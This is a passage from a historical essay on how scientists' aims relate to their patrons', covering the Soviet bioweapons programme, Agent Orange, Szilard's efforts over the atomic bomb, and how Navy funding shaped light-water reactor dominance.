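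The most specific claim comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. He said that Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik never saw the memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

Ovchinnikov is also supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas took this from an interview with a former weapons scientist in 2005, and acknowledges that it may be apocryphal. A 1984 newspaper article has a different version, about vaccines and a virus. Ovchinnikov may have said something like this, but the remark is too weak as evidence of his motives.

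Two other sources are better, though neither is conclusive. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in Moscow and made notes, *Observations from Lederberg* (1985). Ovchinnikov told him that Brezhnev had personally backed the modernisation of Soviet biology for the sake of medicine and agriculture. Ovchinnikov did not mention weapons, but he would hardly have told an American about an illegal programme. In 2013 the head of Ovchinnikov's old institute praised him for convincing the leadership of the need for "biosecurity", and said that three secret decrees had followed. This supports the claim that Ovchinnikov lobbied successfully, though the institute's head described the work as defensive.

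The military had its own advocate in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and was defending it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Genetic engineering gave him a new argument, though a speculative one, since Paul Berg's laboratory did not publish its first experiment in joining DNA until 1972. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff had the final say on military technology, so Ovchinnikov could not have succeeded without support from someone like Smirnov.

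Ovchinnikov very likely promoted the programme, but his reasons largely have to be inferred. Several former colleagues thought he had little interest in weapons and wanted political power and money to distribute. Soviet biologists had no patron except the state, so it is plausible that he offered it weapons in return for laboratories. But the evidence would look much the same if he had wanted the weapons for their own sake.

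### How scientists' and patrons' aims come to match

One reason scientists agree with their patrons is *self-selection*: people who object to a project tend not to join it, or they leave early. Suppose that 1,000 scientists are qualified for a weapons project and 400 of them object to it. If a tenth of the objectors and half of the others take jobs there, 40 of the 340 staff are objectors. If half of those 40 then resign, objectors make up 20 of the remaining 320, or about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the qualified scientists.

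Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, declined to work on the atomic bomb, and Joseph Rotblat left the project before it was finished. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes how the chemist George Kistiakowsky opposed the Vietnam War but helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration, hoping that it would allow the fighting to wind down. When military leaders used the research to opposite effect, he and a few other advisers resigned without public protest. Patrons can also select people, as President Nixon did when he dismantled the existing system of science advisers after several of them publicly opposed his plans. Their replacements more often came from military and industrial work.

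Scientists can select themselves into a project only if they are able to refuse it. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories, so their being there was not evidence of their aims. Some stayed on willingly after their release. Scientists' aims can also change as they work. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled in 1991 that he had secretly hoped the atomic bomb would prove impossible, but that his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in the work.

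The other mechanism is a bargain, in which a scientist accepts the patron's use of the results as the price of doing the work. Let *b* be what the work is worth to the scientist, compared with the next best job, and let *h* be how bad the scientist thinks the patron's use would be. If the probability of that use is *p*₁ with the scientist's help and *p*₀ without it, the scientist will accept when

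*b* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*h*.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *h* is 100. A scientist whose help raises the probability from 80 to 85 per cent counts a loss of 5, which is less than *b*, and accepts. If it raises the probability from 20 to 70 per cent, the loss is 50 and the scientist refuses. Replaceable scientists therefore find the bargain easier to accept, which gives scientists a motive to believe they are replaceable. The calculation can also mislead a group. Ten scientists may each add only a little to the chance of success, yet the project might fail if all ten refused.

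Scientists who share a patron's aim will keep serving it when other money becomes available, but those who have only made a bargain with the patron may leave. Such a bargain can also harm other people. Von Braun accepted the army's terms, but the prisoners and the people in the target cities suffered most of the harm.

### Galston and the defoliants

The plant biologist Arthur Galston, for example, had different aims from the military. In the early 1940s he studied chemicals that affect the growth and flowering of soybeans. Two decades later, American aircraft began spraying herbicides in Vietnam to strip forests and destroy crops. They sprayed about 26,000 square kilometres, or 15 per cent of South Vietnam, and used Agent Orange more than any other mixture.

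Arthur Galston's research preceded the military defoliants and belonged to the same field, but it was not their main source. *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (Meselson, 2017) traces Agent Orange to two other compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which researchers had identified as weedkillers in the 1940s. Chou overstates the connection in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)* by writing that Galston's dissertation led others to develop Agent Orange.

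Meselson gives a larger role to another botanist, Ezra Kraus of the University of Chicago. A few days after the United States entered the Second World War, Kraus proposed that the government develop herbicides to destroy Japan's rice and to kill forests that hid military depots. By late 1945 the Army had tested about a thousand substances on crops. At least one botanist, then, suggested the military use himself rather than losing control of innocent research.

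Galston began lobbying against the spraying in the mid-1960s, with a few colleagues. He warned of lasting damage to plants and of harm to the animals that depended on them, and later of risks to people. The government ended the programme in stages:

- On 29 October 1969 it restricted 2,4,5-T to areas away from the population.
- On 15 April 1970 the Pentagon cancelled all use of Agent Orange in Vietnam, and large-scale defoliation ended in May.
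- On 7 January 1971, twelve days after the White House announced the phase-out, aircraft flew the last mission to destroy crops.

The Yale Alumni Magazine's *A Scientist Turned Ethicist* credits Galston with prompting a Defense Department study that linked the herbicide to birth defects, after which Nixon stopped the spraying. Meselson, however, says the National Cancer Institute had commissioned the decisive study, which was complete by August 1968. By his account, he and two colleagues took it to the president's science adviser in the autumn of 1969, and the first restrictions followed the same day. Meselson was describing his own part in events, but his version is more reliable on this point because he gives dates and documents.

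Galston helped make the spraying controversial, which probably made officials quicker to act on the study. But he did not stop the spraying while the military still valued it highly. Nearly 80 per cent of it took place from 1966 to 1969, during his campaign. By September 1970 even General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, had told Meselson in coarse terms that the programme was worthless, and said that Washington had decided to continue it.

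The Army did not need Galston's agreement. The cryptographers gained influence by publishing because they wanted everyone to have their methods. Publishing does not help a scientist who wants to prevent a particular use, and it may make that use easier.

### Records of what scientists wanted

Larson's late remarks about the polygraph exaggerated his distance from the police, and Kistiakowsky's resignation over Vietnam could likewise mislead historians into thinking he had long been uneasy about weapons. In a memorandum from January 1960, Bridger found that Kistiakowsky, then a presidential adviser, had criticised the Navy and Air Force for not even asking for money to develop ways of delivering chemical and biological agents. Rudolph's horror four decades later similarly contrasts with his earlier approval of camp labour.

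A document's value as evidence of a scientist's aims depends on its intended reader as well as its date. Scientists asking for money have good reason to exaggerate their work's usefulness to the patron, so a grant proposal is weak evidence of shared aims. Letters to friends are usually better, though Haber's letter to Arrhenius was partly an attempt to win over a colleague in a neutral country. Private diaries have fewer such distortions. The most useful evidence would be a proposal and a diary entry that the same person wrote in the same month. If Ovchinnikov had promised the Central Committee weapons while writing in his diary that he only wanted laboratories, historians could tell that he was making a bargain and did not share the Committee's aim.

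Letters and diaries over-represent people who liked to write, and a poll can include the rest. It has to be confidential, and it should also reach people who turned the work down or left, or self-selection will skew the results. Polls of weapons scientists before a weapon's first use are rare, but atomic scientists in Chicago answered one in July 1945.

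## Could the builders of the atomic bomb decide how it was used?

The Chicago poll came near the end of eleven years in which physicists tried to influence what became of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard took part in most of these attempts. He thought of the chain reaction early, knew nearly everyone involved and kept trying after each failure, so his record gives a fair idea of what a determined scientist could do. He had more influence in 1940, when the government had spent very little on the work, than in 1945, when it had spent nearly two billion dollars.

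### A patent and a campaign for secrecy

Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. In such a reaction, each neutron that strikes an atom releases more than one new neutron, so the process multiplies. He did not know which element would behave this way. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, he considered beryllium and iodine but had no money for a systematic search. British law let inventors assign secret patents on weapons to the Crown, and Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty.

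Writers disagree about why Szilard did this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says he wanted to hide the idea from German scientists. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein said that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans, but hoped to make British officials examine the idea and pay for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, a summary of Grace's longer study of Szilard, concludes that the patent achieved neither purpose. It gave Szilard the right to control something no government yet wanted, and by the time governments wanted it, they were at war and patent law no longer mattered.

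News of fission reached the United States in January 1939, and Szilard saw at once that it might produce the chain reaction he had imagined. He planned to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction independently.

Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish research on chain reactions, but Joliot-Curie's group refused. On 22 April 1939 it reported in *Nature* that each fission of uranium released about 3.5 neutrons (the accepted figure is now about 2.5). Either number is enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a project. One publication was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy, as happened later with public-key cryptography.

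Szilard kept urging physicists to withhold their results, with more success. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite slows neutrons well enough for use in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to make what is now called plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

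It is hard to tell how much this helped. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice it. German scientists also thought of plutonium themselves only two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. The delay may have mattered more to the Soviet Union, which learned about plutonium from its spies in 1943. But Soviet physicists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

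Wellerstein thinks the secrecy campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, because it created lasting institutions. Physicists first censored themselves, then their journals screened papers, then civilian agencies took over, and by 1943 the Army was in charge. The people who began this expected it to be temporary. By 1945, however, the Army was using the secrecy Szilard had campaigned for to keep scientists from discussing what to do with the bomb, which hindered his later efforts.

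### How the government took charge

Szilard drafted the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed, and Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it that October. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes an accompanying note in which Szilard suggested appointing someone to link the government and the physicists, and implied that he should have the job. Roosevelt instead set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government scientist. An Army officer on the committee told Szilard that it took two wars to learn whether a weapon was any good. The committee authorised $6,000 for research and took months to hand it over.

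Szilard then drafted another letter for Einstein, threatening to publish a paper explaining how a chain reaction in uranium could work unless the government provided funds. He and Fermi soon received their money, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. The threat may not have been the only reason they were funded, but it is the clearest example of leverage in Szilard's career, because he still controlled his own results.

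Even so, Wellerstein doubts that the letters to Roosevelt affected when the United States built a bomb. The Navy's research laboratory was already looking into fission, and he thinks some other office would soon have set up a similar committee. The push for the large programme came from Britain, where the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had led to an official study, the MAUD report. In 1941 the British sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He took the findings to Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, and both men argued for the programme in Washington.

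They had to convince Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research. Bush disliked scientists who went outside official channels, and had told Lawrence that he was "running the show". He disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report. Once he had the official version, he won Roosevelt's approval for a much larger effort in a single meeting.

Oliphant and Lawrence had therefore helped to change American policy, but they gained no say over the result. British scientists had been advising their government on how to use a bomb as well as how to make one. When Bush explained this to Roosevelt, the president chose instead to reserve policy for himself and a small group that included Bush, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. Bush then told the physicists not to discuss policy or suggest any. Ord considers this a serious mistake. The physicists had thought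 harder than the politicians about an arms race, and the government could have asked for their advice without promising to take it.

The programme's spending rose from $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Roughly two-thirds of the money went on construction and only about 8 per cent on scientific work, including the Los Alamos laboratory.

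No country could train many more first-rate physicists before the war ended, so as a group they were probably harder to replace than ever, but an individual could do much less. In 1940 Szilard could threaten to publish, but once the Army was in charge, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put him under surveillance and considered imprisoning him. Any leverage now depended on many people acting together, and the Army restricted contact between research groups. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the Army ordered younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. They held seminars anyway, but at first did not know that their senior colleagues were discussing the same questions.

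### Bohr and Rotblat

Niels Bohr had better access to political leaders than any other scientist who tried to influence the use of the bomb. He was second only to Einstein in fame among physicists, and had visited Los Alamos after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) quotes the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt. In it, Bohr envisaged a universal agreement in which countries would open their industries and military preparations to one another in return for a guarantee of common security. He thought contacts between scientists might prepare the way.

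In 1944 Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill angrily rejected the idea of approaching the Soviets, but Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed with it. A month later the two leaders signed a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, agreeing to keep the project secret, continue developing the bomb after the war and have Bohr watched. They also wrote that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

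Churchill may have changed Roosevelt's mind, or Roosevelt may only have been polite. Either way, Bohr could not apply pressure by withholding his work, because the project could continue without him. Einstein suggested informing leading scientists in other countries directly, but Bohr refused because it would have broken wartime security rules. In hindsight, telling the Soviets about the bomb would have revealed little, because their spies were already supplying them with details. But Stalin might well have built his own bomb even if he had been told.

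Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, had joined because he feared a German bomb. By his account, once that fear had gone, Groves told a dinner party in 1944 that the project's new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Rotblat left, and von Hippel calls him the only scientist to do so on moral grounds. Most of his colleagues hardly discussed stopping. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

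The officials had considered the question and wanted to go on. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard of no one, and that holding back would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue. Two months later James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. So as spending rose, the scientists lost leverage and officials gained a stronger personal interest in using the bomb.

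### Chicago in 1945

Most of the scientists who objected to dropping the bomb without warning worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had designed the reactors that made plutonium. By 1944 they had largely solved their main problems, so they had time to discuss what would follow. Scientists at Los Alamos were still struggling to finish the bombs, and most were too busy to protest. The protests therefore came mainly from people the Army could manage without.

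Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945. He warned that the United States, with its long coastline, could not easily stop an enemy from smuggling bombs into its cities. Einstein wrote to ask the president to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April without opening the letter. Szilard then used acquaintances in Kansas City, where Harry Truman had begun his career, to get an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him to Byrnes in South Carolina.

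At the meeting, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes later recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a poor impression on him. Szilard warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage. A better presentation probably would not have persuaded Byrnes, because the two men wanted different things.

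The government did consult some scientists. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired the Interim Committee, which was set up to advise on atomic energy. Its scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton told senior colleagues in Chicago that the committee existed, but apparently not what it would advise.

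Seven of those colleagues signed the Franck Report, dated 11 June, ten days after the committee had decided. Their chairman was James Franck, a physicist who had once served in Germany's gas units. They thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and lose the United States the world's trust, so they recommended a demonstration in an uninhabited place. They also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) quotes their observation that ordinary bombing would already have burned most of the major cities.

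Events supported some of this. Stalin had started a weapons programme in 1943, but he made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. But a demonstration might have had much the same effect, since it would also have proved that a bomb could work. The forecast about surrender is harder to judge, because Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war within a few days, and historians still argue about which mattered most.

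Stimson's committee asked its panel whether any demonstration could end the war. Four days after Compton forwarded the Franck Report, the panel answered that it could think of none and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel objects that the question was too narrow because it left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a secret decision to attack without warning. The panel did recommend telling the allies first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, on 21 June the committee reduced this to suggesting that Truman mention a new kind of weapon when he went to Berlin in July.

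The government had therefore listened to the scientists it had chosen, who largely agreed with it. Byers thinks that Compton's covering memo was meant to weaken the Franck Report, and shows that Compton's politics were very different from those of the scientists who wrote it. In 1946 Compton proposed that a world police force armed with atomic bombs should keep the peace. Oppenheimer's sympathies are less clear. Like the police departments that bought from Keeler, officials could rely on the experts who agreed with them.

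The July poll gives a better idea of what the other scientists in Chicago wanted. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope, so colleagues could not easily see each other's answers. Most of the scientists had not quit, so self-selection was a smaller problem than usual. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* gives the count.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
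| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration first | 39 | 26% |
| Two options without military use | 19 | 13% |

Only 15 per cent chose what the government was about to do, but few ruled out military use altogether. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from a blast over open water to an attack on a naval base. *Unexpected Opposition* reports that someone added up the first three options to show that 87 per cent supported some kind of military use. The sum is correct, but it counts people who wanted to warn Japan first as supporters of an attack without warning. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff in Chicago voted, but nobody asked the same questions at Los Alamos, so the poll covered only part of the project.

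Meanwhile, Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. He guessed that a test was near because the Army had suddenly stopped telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos. In his draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people signed it. To attract more support, he wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. In it he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. Seventy people signed, including Szilard.

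Other accounts give different totals for the petition's signatures because they count other drafts or copies. The Nuclear Museum puts the number between 65 and 150. Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Groves kept the petition and the poll until 1 August, then had them filed away, and Truman never saw either.

Szilard's aim for the petition was modest. He thought it important for a large number of scientists to record their moral opposition to using the bomb. Byers doubts that the Franck committee expected its report to change events either. The petition did record the scientists' opposition, although the final version was too mild to express all of it.

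### What Truman decided

The petition did not reach Truman, and he may not have made the decision it concerned. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman did not take part in the decision to use the bomb. The project was already running without him, and he left nearly everything to the people in charge. Groves described the president's role as "noninterference". Byers repeats an older view that Truman made the decision with Byrnes on 1 June, but approving a plan that others have prepared can be mistaken for making the decision.

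Truman intervened once before Hiroshima, when he supported Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto, Japan's former capital, which was at the top of the target list. According to Wellerstein, Truman mistook this for a choice between a city and a military base, and so believed that Hiroshima was a base. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the book, Wellerstein says that Truman learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow so soon. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing "all those kids".

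The historian Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds this argument compelling and calls it the book's most original. The argument depends on inferring what Truman believed, and Wellerstein presents the misunderstanding about Hiroshima as likely rather than certain. The Franck Report had opposed bombing cities. If Truman thought the target was a military base, hearing the scientists' case might have shown him his mistake. The scientists may therefore have failed more because of secrecy and official channels than because their advice was considered and rejected.

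The order of 10 August also shows how quickly a president could take control when he chose to. Another plutonium bomb would have been ready later that month. In 1948, when military leaders wanted access to atomic bombs during the Berlin crisis, Truman told them the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children. He handed over a small number during the Korean War, but kept the sole right to order their use. Wellerstein gives him much of the credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Truman had come to share some of the Chicago scientists' concerns, though not because they had persuaded him.

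### Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb

The scientists did better in the months after the war, when the bomb's existence was public. The War Department had drafted a bill on nuclear research, known as May–Johnson after its sponsors. Younger scientists feared that it would put even university research under military secrecy, but Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly.

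The younger scientists sent representatives to Washington, and within a month they had opened an office and formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of 1945 the bill had stalled. In 1946 Congress instead created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, through a law that Groves suspected Szilard of having written.

By then the scientists had little new technical work to withhold, but they could explain a subject that Congress knew almost nothing about. They were also supporting one part of the government against another, because Truman also wanted civilians in charge. Their success was limited to who held control, and according to Palladium's article, they won civilian control but not control by scientists.

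International control failed, although many officials, including Bush, had wanted it. In September 1945 he warned Truman that a secret arms race could lead to "a very unhappy world", and said that offering to share scientific knowledge would give away little the Soviets could not find out for themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own and run the most dangerous nuclear facilities, an idea Oppenheimer had done much to shape. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a condition that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the talks ended without agreement.

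Formal advice from scientists the government had appointed did not stop the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US government considered a crash programme to develop this new weapon, which might be a thousand times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's main committee of scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against the programme. Truman went ahead with it in January 1950.

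Scientists were divided again, this time over the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes the dispute as the first major split among them. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942, was eager to build the weapon. Truman was also under political pressure at home and knew that the Soviet Union might build one first. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion the next year.

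In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. He could not advise the government on secret weapons without it, so his work as an adviser ended. Officials cited his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had often helped the government get what it wanted, by supporting military use of the bomb in 1945, stopping Szilard's petition at Los Alamos and backing the May–Johnson bill, but this did not guarantee him a continuing role.

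The Soviet Union treated its scientists' advice much the same way. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev that most of a planned series of large nuclear tests was unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Two years later Khrushchev and President Kennedy banned all tests except those underground.

Public alarm had helped bring about the ban. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the chemist Linus Pauling later collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing in the atmosphere. In the late 1960s Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two senior government advisers, published an article explaining how an attacker could defeat a planned American missile defence system. Congress took notice largely because people in the suburbs objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors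 nearby. The system narrowly survived a Senate vote, and a treaty limited such defences in 1972. In both cases scientists gave facts to a public that already had its own reasons to object. The bombing of Hiroshima faced no such public opposition beforehand, because American voters did not know about the bomb until the government had used it, and the people of Hiroshima had no vote in the United States.

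### Was the task impossible?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from the wartime failures that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*). Lerangis's article for Palladium makes a similar case by comparing Szilard with Bush. In 1940 Bush went round Washington gathering support for a new research agency, then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. He admitted that this was "an end run" around established channels. He succeeded because he knew how the government worked, had colleagues ready to staff the agency and was willing to leave policy to others.

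The hydrogen bomb supports Burja and Lerangis's view, since even a committee of official advisers could not stop it. Stimson's success over Kyoto supports it too, because he ran the War Department and saw the president regularly. Oliphant is a counterexample, because he held no American office yet probably did more than Szilard to bring about the Manhattan Project. Burja and Lerangis could reply that they wrote "reliably", and that Oliphant was lucky. He was also offering the government a weapon, which was easier than asking it not to use one, as Szilard did in 1945.

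One reader of Langosco's post thought Szilard and Bohr had failed because the task was so hard. Officials saw them as experts on making the bomb and had no reason to defer to them on what to do with it. Langosco partly agreed, and cited a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute which found that international control in 1946 would have needed radically different historical circumstances.

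This objection is strong for international control. Bush was as much an insider as Burja and Lerangis could ask for, and Truman hoped to avoid an arms race, but neither could make Stalin agree. The objection is much weaker for the bombing of Japan, where the American government alone made the decision. Stimson changed a target, and Truman stopped the attacks with a single order. The government could also have tried a warning or a demonstration, though it might not have ended the war.

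Burja and Lerangis's advice therefore seems sound where one government can decide, but even presidents could not get an agreement that a rival refused. Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. This version is less surprising but fits the evidence better.

Ord and Grace ask whether the scientists' efforts did any good when they succeeded. Ord thinks the scientists showed great foresight and had some notable successes, but that their overall effect was not obviously beneficial. Grace concludes that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was already far behind for other reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Power of the Individual* presents Szilard as an inspiring example of how one determined person can influence public policy.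 He did influence it, but the examples support Ord and Grace more, because the papers he kept secret may not have mattered and the civilian agency he helped to secure built thousands of weapons.

The scientists' technical work also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages that may have saved Soviet physicists a year or two. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb to deter Germany, but by 1949 their work had contributed to a Soviet bomb.

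It is also unclear whether the world would have been safer if Szilard had won in 1945. Most of the atomic scientists thought that using the bomb would set a precedent for using it again. That July, Teller suggested that using it might instead show people how terrible it was and make peace more likely. An arms race followed, as Szilard had feared, but nobody has used the bomb in war since Nagasaki. One reason was Truman's horror at what had happened, and a demonstration in a desert might not have affected him the same way.

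Palladium's article raises the possibility that Szilard could have kept control of the bomb if he had built it with his own organisation. He would have needed several tons of uranium, separation plants or large reactors, and more than a billion dollars. Only a government could have paid for that during the war.

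## Would other funding have produced another technology?

After the war, governments continued to pay for most reactor research, and their choices still affect how nuclear power stations work. Most of these stations use *light-water reactors*, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. The US Navy paid for the early development of these reactors because it wanted engines for submarines, and an electricity company might have chosen a different design.

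### From submarines to power stations

The idea for the Navy's reactor design came from outside the service. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had helped design the wartime plutonium reactors, suggested in September 1944 that a power reactor could use pressurized water (Roberto and Nestor, 2014, *Alvin M. Weinberg*). By 1946, he and a colleague had completed the analysis that the Navy later built on.

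Captain Hyman Rickover, who later ran the Navy's reactor programme, studied at Oak Ridge after the war. He initially preferred liquid sodium as a coolant because it let a reactor turn more of its heat into useful power. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran writes in his notes on Weinberg's memoir that Weinberg changed Rickover's mind by pointing out that water was simpler. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also credits talks with Weinberg for Rickover's recommendation of pressurised water in 1950.

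The Navy then tried both coolants at sea. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, used water. The *Seawolf*, which followed, used sodium, but after a few years the Navy replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one (Rofer 2015, *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*). Light water therefore beat its main rival in use, but in a submarine, where a compact engine matters much more than it does on land.

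The light-water reactor's move to land owed a good deal to haste. In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave a speech at the United Nations promoting peaceful uses of nuclear power. The quickest way to build a civilian power station was for Rickover's team to adapt a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. Builders broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months, and the station was running less than four years later. In his memoir, Weinberg called light water's arrival on land "entirely due to Rickover's dominance in reactor development". He wrote this decades later, but he had proposed the design himself and had no obvious reason to play down its merits.

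Public money also made light-water reactors cheaper for electricity companies. The US Department of Energy (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and 10 per cent by the early 1960s. On average, around 40 per cent of the Commission's research money went to power reactors. The government also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. The department's estimate of that subsidy is very uncertain, but by 2005 the subsidy was worth at least as much as all the Commission's spending on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States already had plants that made it for bombs.

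### How the first buyer can settle the choice

Economist Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) made the light water reactor a standard example of lock-in. Cowan argued that the design was considered inferior to others but dominated the market, largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily. His explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology gets better or cheaper as more people use it.

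A simple learning curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubles. If the first unit costs *C*, the *n*th costs *C* × 0.8^(log₂ *n*). The table compares a design whose first unit costs 100 with a better one whose first unit costs 80.

| Units of that design built | Cost of the early design | Cost of the rival |
|---|---|---|
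| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 51 |
| 8 | 51 | 41 |
| 16 | 41 | 33 |

The rival is cheaper in every row. But once a navy has bought eight units of the early design, the next customer must choose between a ninth unit at 49 and the rival's first at 80. A buyer who switched would pay more for each unit until the rival's eighth, which would cost 41, the same as a sixteenth unit of the early design. By then the buyer would have spent about 70 more in all. Later units of the rival would be cheaper, but the buyer would not recover the 70 until about the thirtieth. An electricity company that needs one or two reactors will not make the switch, and would rather let another company go first. A government could afford to switch. Whoever buys the first units can therefore settle the choice for everyone who follows.

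Nextgov reports that the US government was the dominant early buyer of transistors and integrated circuits, the chips inside computers, and that its orders led manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable.

Reactors fit this pattern less well, because their costs rose. In 1964 Weinberg announced that economic nuclear power had arrived, after General Electric agreed to build a light-water station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $129 per kilowatt. According to Touran's notes, prices were about three times General Electric's list by the end of the decade. Falling costs therefore cannot have kept rivals out. Light water's early start gave it other advantages, such as established suppliers, trained operators and regulators who understood the design. Buyers may also have ordered light-water reactors because they expected costs to fall, even though costs rose.

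Other countries provide better evidence of what different patrons would have done. Britain and France began with reactors that used graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. These ran on natural uranium, which suited countries with little enrichment capacity, and could also make plutonium for weapons. Canada, which had worked on heavy water during the war, built power stations that used it. France switched to light water in 1969. Britain did not open its first light-water power station until 1995, and Canada's stations still use heavy water. Different patrons therefore produced different reactors, and some of those designs lasted as long as a government supported them.

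### Did light water win on merit?

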